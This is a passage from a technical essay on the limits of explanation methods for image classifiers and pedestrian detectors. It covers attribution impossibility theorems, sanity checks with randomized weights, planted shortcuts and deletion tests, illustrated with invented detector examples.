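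Barez and colleagues list applying methods for studying internal mechanisms beyond transformers as an open problem, which matters here because many detectors are built from convolutional layers. They also consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with crucial failures that ordinary testing misses. For now, a sparse autoencoder is better for suggesting concepts that an engineer can then test by editing images than for supporting a claim that the detector has learned no others.

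### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the whole network. For the pedestrian detector, it could be a decision tree that takes a few facts about each person, such as their distance, the lighting, whether their legs are visible and whether there are stripes under their feet, and predicts whether the detector will find them. An engineer can read the tree's rules and see, for example, that it predicts the detector will miss people on bare asphalt at dusk.

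The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is how often it agrees with the original, which can be misleading. If the detector finds 98% of pedestrians, a tree with the single rule "always found" agrees with it 98% of the time and explains none of the misses. The engineer should report agreement separately for people the detector found and people it missed. Even a tree that agrees closely with the detector on both groups can misidentify the cause of its results. Stripes and street lamps often occur together, so a tree could use lamps where the detector uses stripes and still make nearly the same predictions.

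### Models designed to be explained

A concept bottleneck model avoids imitation by making the named concepts part of the calculation. It first predicts concepts from the image and then uses only those predictions to choose the class. A bottleneck version of the pedestrian detector might compute "head", "legs" and "upright posture" for each candidate and derive the pedestrian score from these three values. A developer can also correct a concept value, for example by changing "legs" from 0.2 to 1, and check whether the model then finds the person.

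Nguyen and colleagues name three drawbacks of the original design. It needs expensive concept labels for a large dataset. Its concepts apply to the whole picture and not to a location in it, which is a serious gap for detection. And forcing all information through a few concepts can make the model less accurate than one without that restriction. Later variants reduce some of these problems. One removes the need for hand labels by comparing images with text descriptions in a model trained on both to obtain concept values. Another adds the concepts to an existing network and largely keeps its accuracy.

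A more basic objection is that a concept's value may not measure what its name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Margeloiu and others showing that bottleneck models can find shortcuts in the data and ignore the defined concepts. Suppose, for example, that "legs" is 0.7 for people on bare asphalt and 0.9 for people on stripes, although their legs are equally visible. The last step could then learn to require a value above 0.8. Judging by the list of concepts, the detector would seem to rely on legs, but its output would depend on the stripes, which change the "legs" value.

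An engineer can test whether the predicted concept values carry information beyond what their names describe by replacing each value with the correct 0 or 1. If overall accuracy falls, the original values probably did carry other information. She can also compare the "legs" values for the same people before and after painting out the stripes.

Prototype models explain a decision by comparing the input with learned examples. A prototype-part classifier compares patches of a new image with prototypes and adds up the similarities, so its explanation has the form "this patch looks like that one". But the classifier measures similarity between activations. A patch showing the woman's feet may match a prototype because of the shoes or the white paint beneath them, and the pair of pictures looks equally convincing either way.

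PIEDet, the detector by Xiang and colleagues that makes prototype matching part of its classification, uses one prototype per class at each of three levels of resolution. With $z_{ij}$ for the features at position $(i,j)$, $\hat p_k$ for the prototype of class $k$ scaled to length 1, and $b_k$ for a constant, the response is

$$S_{k,ij} = \sigma\big(\langle z_{ij}, \hat p_k\rangle + b_k\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. This is less unusual than the word "prototype" suggests. The last step of an ordinary one-stage detector also typically multiplies the features at each position by a learned vector for each class and adds a constant. What distinguishes PIEDet is mainly its training, which pushes the prototypes of different classes apart and rewards high responses inside the labelled boxes.

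Its accuracy shows that explainable designs need not perform worse. Besides the gains in fog and poor light, Xiang and colleagues report 66.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 62.3% for the standard detector YOLOv8, at a slightly higher speed. But on the low-light images, rewarding responses inside the boxes without the other two additions reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 58.6%. Accuracy reached 69.1% only when this was combined with the other two, which separate the prototypes and match each level to objects of a suitable size. Xiang and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences between these figures may not be reliable.

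PIEDet's explanation maps are also no more faithful than ODAM's by the usual tests. ODAM did better in the deletion test on all three datasets, scoring 0.357 against 0.379 on the low-light images (lower is better). In the insertion test, ODAM did better on the low-light images and PIEDet did better on the two foggy sets. Because it has to use one map for all objects of a class, PIEDet may be at a disadvantage in this comparison.

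The objection to named concepts applies here too. A strong match at the woman's position may come partly from the stripes, as with the attention maps of transformer detectors. Because the training rewards responses inside the boxes, we'd expect the maps to stay on the object whether or not the detector uses the surroundings. Editing the image would show whether PIEDet uses them, as it does for any other detector.

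### Untested concepts and rare inputs

Network Dissection and TCAV can't find a concept that nobody has labelled or collected pictures for. Bau and colleagues point out that a channel gets a low score if Broden doesn't include what it detects, even if a person would find it clear. Bottleneck models have the same limitation, since their developers choose the concepts before training. All of these methods would have missed the blue padding in the aeroplane pictures, because people don't think of padding as part of a photograph.

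SpRAy and sparse autoencoders don't need such a list, but they depend on how often a pattern occurs. The source tag was in about a fifth of the horse pictures, whereas a random sample of 5,000 frames has a 61% chance of missing a circumstance that occurs in one frame out of 10,000. If the sample does include it, one or two maps wouldn't form a group that anybody notices. Rare cases also have little effect on a TCAV score, since two of the 200 people in the example can change it by at most 0.01.

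Suppose the detector has learned to rely on the reflective strips of school bags at dusk. No engineer has collected pictures of these strips, so TCAV will not test for them. Only 12 of the 40,000 people detected in the test data wear such a bag after sunset, so SpRAy will probably spread their 12 maps among larger groups. The weakness could then go unnoticed until the detector misses a child with a plain bag.

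## What mathematics says an explanation can establish

An engineer can search for rare weaknesses by collecting more images, but some limits on explanations remain no matter how many she collects. Researchers have proved that the same explanation can fit networks that behave quite differently. Each proof relies on assumptions about the network, the explanation method and the question, and an engineer can sometimes avoid the limit by changing one of them.

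### Complete attributions and nearby changes

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning their attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. They are also linear, meaning the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the attributions for each. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The proof requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

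An invented example with a single input shows why. Let $x$ be the contrast between the white stripes of a crossing and the road, from 0 for bare asphalt to 1 for fresh paint. The paint in this frame is worn, so $x = 0.6$, and the baseline is bare asphalt. Two detectors give the woman on the crossing these scores:

$$f_A(x) = \min(1,\ 0.2 + x), \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 0.2 + 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.4 \\ 1.4 - x & \text{if } x > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

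| Stripe contrast | 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.6 (this frame) | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Detector B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both detectors, but slightly fresher paint raises A's score and lowers B's. Any rule that uses only the attribution to predict whether the score will rise must treat the two detectors alike. If it predicts a rise with probability $p$, it is right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1-p$, so its average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as a coin flip.

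Linearity extends the argument to many inputs. If the score is a sum of separate functions of the stripes, the lighting and the woman's coat, integrated gradients and SHAP credit each input with the change in its own function. Swapping A's stripe function for B's then leaves every attribution unchanged. SHAP's baseline is an average over a dataset, but adjusting B at contrasts far from 0.6 can cancel any difference in that average. The construction needs contrasts outside the engineer's question, so it would fail if the question covered the whole range of baseline images.

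An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. A third detector might score 0.8 on bare asphalt, 0.8 on this crossing and only 0.3 when the paint is worn down to a contrast of 0.3. The stripes would get an attribution of 0, even though that extra wear would make the detector miss the woman.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it guarantees that some networks defeat the method, but not that the engineer's detector is one of them. If nine out of ten trained detectors behaved like A, she could predict a rising score and usually be right. But her prediction would rely on knowing how detectors usually behave, and she would need separate evidence for that. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on images, conclusions drawn from attributions were about as reliable as guessing, so the problem is probably not limited to contrived functions.

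Giving up completeness also helps. The plain gradient at 0.6 is +1 for A and −1 for B, so it separates them, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it succeeds for very small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes from their result that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. But the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the frame. B's slope at 0.6 suggests that fading the paint will raise the score, which is true only down to a contrast of 0.4. Below that, the score falls.

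*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) states this limit more generally. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might plausibly be. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about differentiable functions, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. The paper also derives conditions under which such methods become informative.

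An extra assumption, such as a limit on how fast the slope can change, can help. Suppose the engineer knew that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of contrast. A slope of +1 at 0.6 would then guarantee that the score rises as contrast increases from 0.1 to 1. With a limit of 200, the guarantee would cover only contrast changes of less than 0.005. Without a tight limit for her detector, she learns very little from the gradient about realistic changes to the road.

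The most practical way around the theorem is to run the detector again. One run at a contrast of 0.7 separates A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods. For a question about 10 pixels, their guarantee requires roughly 20,000 evaluations, which would take under five minutes at the 14 milliseconds per run that Petsiuk and colleagues measured for YOLOv3. However, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even if each extra pixel only doubled it, 30 pixels would take about nine years.

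Safety questions are rarely about single pixels. The engineer could render 300 random combinations of paint contrast, sun angle and coat colour. If the detector finds the woman in all 300, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it would miss the woman in fewer than 1% of combinations drawn in the same way. This claim doesn't depend on any attribution map, though the engineer may have got the idea of varying the paint from one.

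### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

The gradient's success with detectors A and B assumed that the score itself was the quantity of interest. Many explanations start instead from a logit, which is a class score before softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a classifier's predictions don't determine the gradients of its logits. If $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $g$ is any function of the image, then

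$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. Suppose the logits are 3 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "cyclist", which gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.88. A second network with logits of 8 and 6 gives the same 0.88. If the extra 5 comes from the brightness of a patch of sky, the second network's map for the pedestrian logit will highlight the sky, which has no effect on the prediction. More generally, it is possible to alter a network's explanations while its predictions stay the same.

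An engineer can avoid this ambiguity by targeting the difference between the pedestrian and cyclist logits, or the probability after softmax, because $g$ cancels in both. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) compared two versions of an image classifier that gave the same probabilities, and found that maps of the logits differed greatly while maps of the probabilities were unchanged. This ambiguity arises in detectors that use softmax, such as Faster R-CNN. It doesn't arise in the many detectors, including FCOS, that convert each class score to a confidence separately, because anything added to a score then changes the confidence.

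These targets don't make gradients fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that gradients can differ significantly even when the outputs do not. For example, adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a score changes the score by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why ordinary networks produce sensible-looking maps even if logit gradients can be almost anything. They propose that a logit also acts as an implicit model, up to a constant, of what images of its class look like, so its gradient points towards more typical examples of the class. They tested this on small photographs by adding a training term that brought the implicit model closer to the real images. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When they made the implicit model worse, the maps became less structured and less explanatory.

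These experiments may explain ordinary networks, but that remains a conjecture. If it is right, a map that neatly outlines the woman may reflect what the network has learned about how pedestrians look, not what it uses to tell her from a cyclist. The same reasoning applies to the deletion test, where a drop in the logit may only show that the picture has become less typical, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the drop in probability or accuracy instead.

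The way software encodes an image can also change a map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients gave them different maps when the baseline was zero, but the same maps when the baseline was a black image. Zero stands for white in the second encoding, so pure white stripes would get no attribution with a zero baseline, just as the black coat gets none with a black baseline.

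### Relevance rules that lose the class

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation use the $z^+$ rule, which passes relevance backwards only through positive contributions. The gamma rule approaches the $z^+$ rule as the extra weight on positive contributions grows. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that the $z^+$ rule gradually erases the influence of the later layers, which distinguish between classes.

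The rule amounts to multiplying the relevance by one table of non-negative shares per layer. Take an invented network with two neurons in every layer and the same shares each time:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Explaining "pedestrian" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and explaining "cyclist" starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "pedestrian" | Relevance for "cyclist" |
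|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer averages the two starting points a little more, and after five layers the explanations are nearly the same. The possible results lie in a cone that narrows with every multiplication towards a single direction, so the product of the tables converges to a matrix of rank one. The theorem excludes some special cases, such as columns that have no non-zero entry in common.

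Negative shares can prevent this. With 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, the difference between the two explanations doubles at every layer. Such a rule keeps the class information but also amplifies small disturbances. Sixt and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. Rules with enough negative relevance didn't converge, but their maps were rather noisy.

The theorem describes an infinite product, but real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect on 200 photographs, using the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the affected methods, the map for the correct class and the map for a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1, the value for identical images. For other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because the standard test pictures contain only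 one class of object, and because people can easily blame the network for an odd map.

The result applies only to certain rules. Sixt and colleagues found no such convergence in the basic relevance rule, and they exempt integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and methods that cover parts of the image. A common compromise uses the basic rule for the last, fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule for the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, this let the later layers change the brightness of whole areas of the map but not the details within them. In ResNet-50, it didn't solve the problem.

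In a detector, convolutional layers pass relevance only between nearby positions, so the mixing is partly local. A map for the woman could therefore differ clearly from a map for a man across the street, while her pedestrian map could still match her cyclist map. An engineer can check for such a match by computing both of her maps. Deletion tests, which cover parts of the image, may not reveal the problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that many of these methods do well in such tests even though they are insensitive to changes in the network's weights.

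### Feature visualization

Model-based explanations have the same kind of limits. Feature visualization is a popular way to describe a single unit of a network, such as one channel. It synthesizes an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines how well such images allow someone to predict the unit's response to other inputs.

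Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × legs + 0.1 × stripes and another computes 0.1 × legs + 0.9 × stripes, where each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when legs and stripes are fully present, and their minimum of 0 when both are absent. Visualizing what maximizes each unit therefore produces the same image, legs on a crossing. On an empty crossing, the first unit gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9.

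Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Someone who knows only the inputs that give the highest and lowest responses, and the responses themselves, can guess the midpoint for any new input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks, no other method that uses only this information guarantees a smaller error. Nor does this information guarantee a correct answer on whether a new image's response is nearer the maximum or the minimum. It doesn't help to know that the function is convex or that it never falls as an input rises, though it does help to know that the function is a straight line in a single input.

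A photograph of an empty crossing would distinguish the two units, so adding real images to the visualizations avoids the theorem's limit in this case. But methods such as Network Dissection use only a channel's strongest responses to real images and leave out weaker responses, which may also affect a detection.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1, processes the synthetic image for a class with the same units as photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the match was about as poor as between photographs of unrelated classes, and it improved only in the last third. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. The experiment covers visualizations of last-layer units in one network, so it is weaker evidence about other designs than the theorem is.

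### Claims about one detection

For the woman on the crossing, the theorems leave some claims standing and remove the support for others:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Painting asphalt over the stripes in this frame lowers her score from 0.91 to 0.34 | Yes, because it reports two runs of the detector |
| The attributions add up to the difference between her score and the baseline score | Yes, if the method is complete and the calculation accurate |
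| A tiny increase in this pixel's brightness raises her confidence score | Yes, if the gradient of that score is positive |
| The stripes have a large positive attribution, so fresher paint would raise her score | No |
| The stripes have an attribution of zero, so the detector ignores them | No |
| The map shows why the detector chose "pedestrian" over "cyclist" | Not if the rule gives both classes the same map |

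A highlighted region also need not contain any evidence of a pedestrian. Suppose the brightness of one patch combines a signal from a pedestrian with some glare, while a patch of sky contains only the glare. A good detector could subtract the sky's brightness from the first patch's to cancel the glare, even though the sky is statistically unrelated to whether anyone is there. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give suppressors a non-zero attribution. A map that highlights the sky is faithful, since the detector does use it. If an engineer mistook the sky for a shortcut and trained the detector to ignore it, the detector would perform worse in low sun.

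A claim about which feature matters most to a detector may no longer hold after the detector is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete in ordering every pair of features. The core proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. Suppose stripes and street lamps nearly always occur together, and two training runs give equally accurate detectors, one relying more on stripes and the other on lamps. A faithful ranking puts stripes first for one detector and lamps first for the other, so it can't be the same for both. A carmaker can give up stability and keep a faithful ranking for the one set of weights in its cars, but it then has to produce a new ranking whenever it retrains the detector, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

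## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

A theorem can prove that an explanation method fails on some network, but a carmaker needs to know how well the method works on its own detector. That is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary detection. Researchers therefore design experiments where they know part of the answer beforehand. They destroy what a network has learned, plant a fault in its training data, or delete the highlighted pixels and see how far the score falls. Most of these experiments use image classifiers because, as Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad point out, research on explaining object detectors is still relatively scarce.

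### Networks with random weights

Suppose an engineer replaces every weight in the pedestrian detector with a random number. The detector can no longer detect anything, so if the map still neatly outlines the woman, it can't be showing what the detector had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomizing networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the map with the original after each step. Their largest network, Inception v3, classifies photographs, and the smaller ones classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

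Another version of the test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it got over 95% of those labels right. The network could only memorize the labels, because they no longer had anything to do with the images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Map after randomizing the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
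|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object stays visible, signs change | Outline of the object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays the same | Changes, but still looks plausible |

Guided backpropagation modifies the plain gradient by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too.

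The result for integrated gradients depends on how the software displays the map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. If white stripes have a pixel value of 1 and asphalt 0.2, random gradients with an average size of 0.5 give them attributions of about 0.5 and 0.1, but with random signs. When Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. An engineer whose software shows only absolute values would miss this change.

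Passing the test is not strong evidence for a method. Grad-CAM passes, although it can highlight the wrong pedestrian in a street scene. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that even pure noise passes. A common measure of how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

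where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method returned fresh noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and the similarity would be close to zero as well, which is an excellent result in this test. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so part of their good performance may come from the noise.

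Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same. Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if those don't respond to a patch of plain road, the patch stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. Strong activations tend to stay influential. By their formula, when one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another of the same size and its contribution through random weights is positive, the weaker group's contribution is larger at most about 6% of the time. Skip connections preserve even more. In the image classifier ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores after one layer was randomized, so a faithful map should change little.

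These effects can reverse a ranking of methods. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map rated highest in 1,000 photographs and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than both on the random-weight test. They conclude that the random-weight test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

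A failure can also be misleading. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct maps for a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two correct maps differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for an untrained one. It also passed a test that used digits with added shapes. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

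*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to pre-trained detectors and treats a pass as applying to that combination of detector and method. A randomized detector will rarely output a box around the woman, so the engineer has to keep the same candidate as the target, even if its box has moved. The test reveals little about D-RISE, which computes its map entirely from the detector's outputs, so the map changes automatically when the outputs do.

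### Planted faults

A planted fault provides a more specific test than random weights, because the experimenter knows which part of the image the network uses. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then showed it backgrounds without any animals, and it chose the class paired with the background 97% of the time. This check is essential because a network can ignore a planted shortcut, in which case a map that leaves the background dark would be right.

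They computed maps with 15 methods and compared them with two ideal answers. The first is a mask that puts all the relevance on the background and none on the animal. The second multiplies this mask by the map that the same method gives for the background alone. The table shows average similarities for eight of the methods, where 1 means the maps are identical.

| Method | Similarity to plain background mask | Similarity to weighted mask |
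|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, ranks first by one standard and nearly last by the other. The weighted mask already contains the method's own map of the background, so a high similarity mostly shows that the method treats the background the same way with and without an animal. A method could do this and still be wrong about which parts of the bamboo matter. The plain mask has the opposite problem because it gives every background pixel equal weight, though the network may need only a few stalks.

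Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the similarity scores against random noise, which scored nearly zero. An edge detector would be a harder comparison, since a bamboo forest is full of edges. A better design would also train a second network on birds and dogs with mixed backgrounds, then apply the explanation method to both networks on the same picture. If the bamboo is bright on both maps, the method has not revealed the shortcut.

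*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a similar planted background to check its own tests of explanation methods. A squared and smoothed version of integrated gradients did better than the ordinary version in those tests and came closer to the known answer for the planted shortcut. This agreement supports the tests, but it comes from one model with one kind of shortcut.

Other faults left hardly any trace in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data, then compared maps of the same training picture from a network trained with the correct label and one trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. An engineer who suspects labelling errors in her pedestrian data, such as people the labellers missed, is therefore unlikely to find them by looking at maps. In some settings, maps of unfamiliar inputs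 also resembled those from a network trained on that kind of input, so a normal-looking map is no evidence that the input is similar to the detector's training data.

Even when a map shows the fault, people may not act on it. In the same study, 54 people played quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

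| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps of the background-dependent classifier highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some of them recommended it anyway. They rejected the classifier with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because of its wrong predictions. A shortcut that still gives correct predictions on the test images is therefore easier to overlook, and ordinary testing misses it too.

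In the background experiment, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines the harder case, in which the inspector doesn't suspect the shortcut beforehand. It concludes that explanations have often helped to confirm a suspected shortcut but seem to be poor at revealing an unexpected one. The detector that relies on the reflective strips of school bags shows why this is plausible. A map of a child at dusk would be bright around the shoulders, and an engineer who didn't suspect the bags would conclude that the detector was responding to the upper body and investigate no further.

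### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Planting a fault means training a new network, so the result applies to that network and not the one in the car. Deletion and insertion tests work on the finished detector. They assume only that removing important pixels should lower the score more than removing unimportant ones, so they don't need a complete correct map.

In an invented example, two maps rank the same pixels of the frame that shows the woman. The engineer deletes a quarter of the pixels at a time, starting with the highest-ranked.

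| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Map B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Map A has the smaller area, so it gives a higher rank to the pixels that the detector needs. But the result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, and not only because blank patches look unnatural. In the earlier example, covering the woman's dark coat left her score at 0.89 with black and 0.45 with light grey. Covering the stripes with black left 0.22. Suppose that covering them with light grey leaves 0.60, because light grey still stands out against the asphalt. A map that ranks the stripes first then wins the deletion test with black filling, and a map that ranks the coat first wins with light grey. Both results are valid, because each filling removes a different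 kind of evidence and so tests a different aspect of the detector.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, found such a reversal in a real network. They measured how much further the score falls when they delete the regions a map highlights than when they delete random ones. When they filled the deleted regions with a blur, their three methods based on image segments did worse than random, with average differences between −0.76 and −1.06. When they used the image's average colour instead, the differences were between +0.78 and +2.36. A few images dominated these averages, and none of the confidence intervals excluded zero, so the experiment doesn't establish which order is right, but it does show that a ranking based on one filling can be unreliable. The choice of filling can also favour a method unfairly, for example if the method makes its maps by blurring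 regions and the test blurs them too.

Retraining after removal avoids the problem of unfamiliar patches. Hooker and others proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 30% on each map, with a constant colour.
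3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

The new network was trained on images with blank patches, so a fall in accuracy suggests lost information. However, the test measures what information the images still contain, while a safety case needs evidence of what the original network used. If the pedestrian detector relies on stripes, a faithful map ranks them first and ROAR removes them. The new network then learns to use heads and legs instead, its accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. Object detection adds another problem. If a map covers exactly the pedestrian, the blank patch has the shape of a person, and the new network can use that shape to place the box. ROAR also requires a full training run for every combination of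 method and share of pixels removed, which is a lot of computation for evidence about a different network.

### Maps made without the network

A fall in the score after deletion means little without a comparison, since deleting almost anything from a picture changes the score somewhat. Kuturin and colleagues therefore include three trivial maps computed without the network: random noise, a central blob and the output of an edge detector. Their network classifies photographs from product reviews as AI-generated or not. Although they call it a detector, it labels the whole picture and draws no boxes.

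They tested 17 maps, including the blob and the edge map, against the random map on 200 photographs with a local AI edit and 60 fully generated ones. For each photograph, they blurred the regions in each map's order and recorded the average fall in the score. A map passed if its advantage over the random map had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. Twelve maps passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. The table shows some of the results, with a star where the interval includes zero. The "Pointing" column gives the results of the pointing game, with the edited region as the target.

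| Map | Advantage, edited photos | Advantage, generated photos | Pointing | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (one patch at a time) | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.605 | 44.9 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.420 | 2.2 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.170 | 1.0 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006* | −0.042 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002* | −0.016* | 0.205 | 0.2 |
| Blob in the middle | +0.037* | −0.058 | 0.560 | under 0.1 |
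| Edge detector | +0.015* | −0.037* | 0.650 | 0.3 |

RISE, the random-mask method behind D-RISE, did about as well as occlusion. No form of Grad-CAM was demonstrably better than noise on either set. Attention rollout came third on both, which is surprising because it uses only the image encoder's attention weights. Its map would stay the same even if the part of the network that makes the decision had random weights. Rollout can therefore identify regions that matter to the score without explaining the decision, perhaps because the encoder concentrates its attention on the informative parts of a picture.

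The results also depended on the network. An earlier version had learned to recognize file compression instead of AI generation, and it classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as genuine. On those photographs, no map did demonstrably better than noise. The network's scores were already low, so deleting regions could hardly reveal what had raised them. The same problem would arise with missed pedestrians such as the boy between the parked cars, whose score of 0.31 has little room to fall.

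The ranking probably doesn't carry over to driving. Traces of AI generation can be spread over the whole picture, while a pedestrian is a compact object, and Kuturin and colleagues note that several methods beat a random map in another study that used pictures of objects. Their network is also a transformer with a single output, and they tested it with only one filling, so the results for Grad-CAM don't show how it would behave in a convolutional pedestrian detector. Comparing methods with trivial maps is still useful for driving, but the trivial maps need to be harder to beat. A blob in the middle of the frame would be easy to beat because it would miss most pedestrians. A blob in the middle of each detected box would cover the woman's torso, and deleting that would lower her score sharply. If ODAM or D-RISE can't beat this second blob, the test hasn't shown that its map adds anything to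 the detector's box.

### Overlap with the labelled box

The pointing game is flawed because the same blob would score higher than ODAM. In Zhao and Chan's tests of ODAM, every detected box fitted the labelled one closely, so a blob in the middle of the detected box would have scored 100%, compared with ODAM's 91.9% on COCO.

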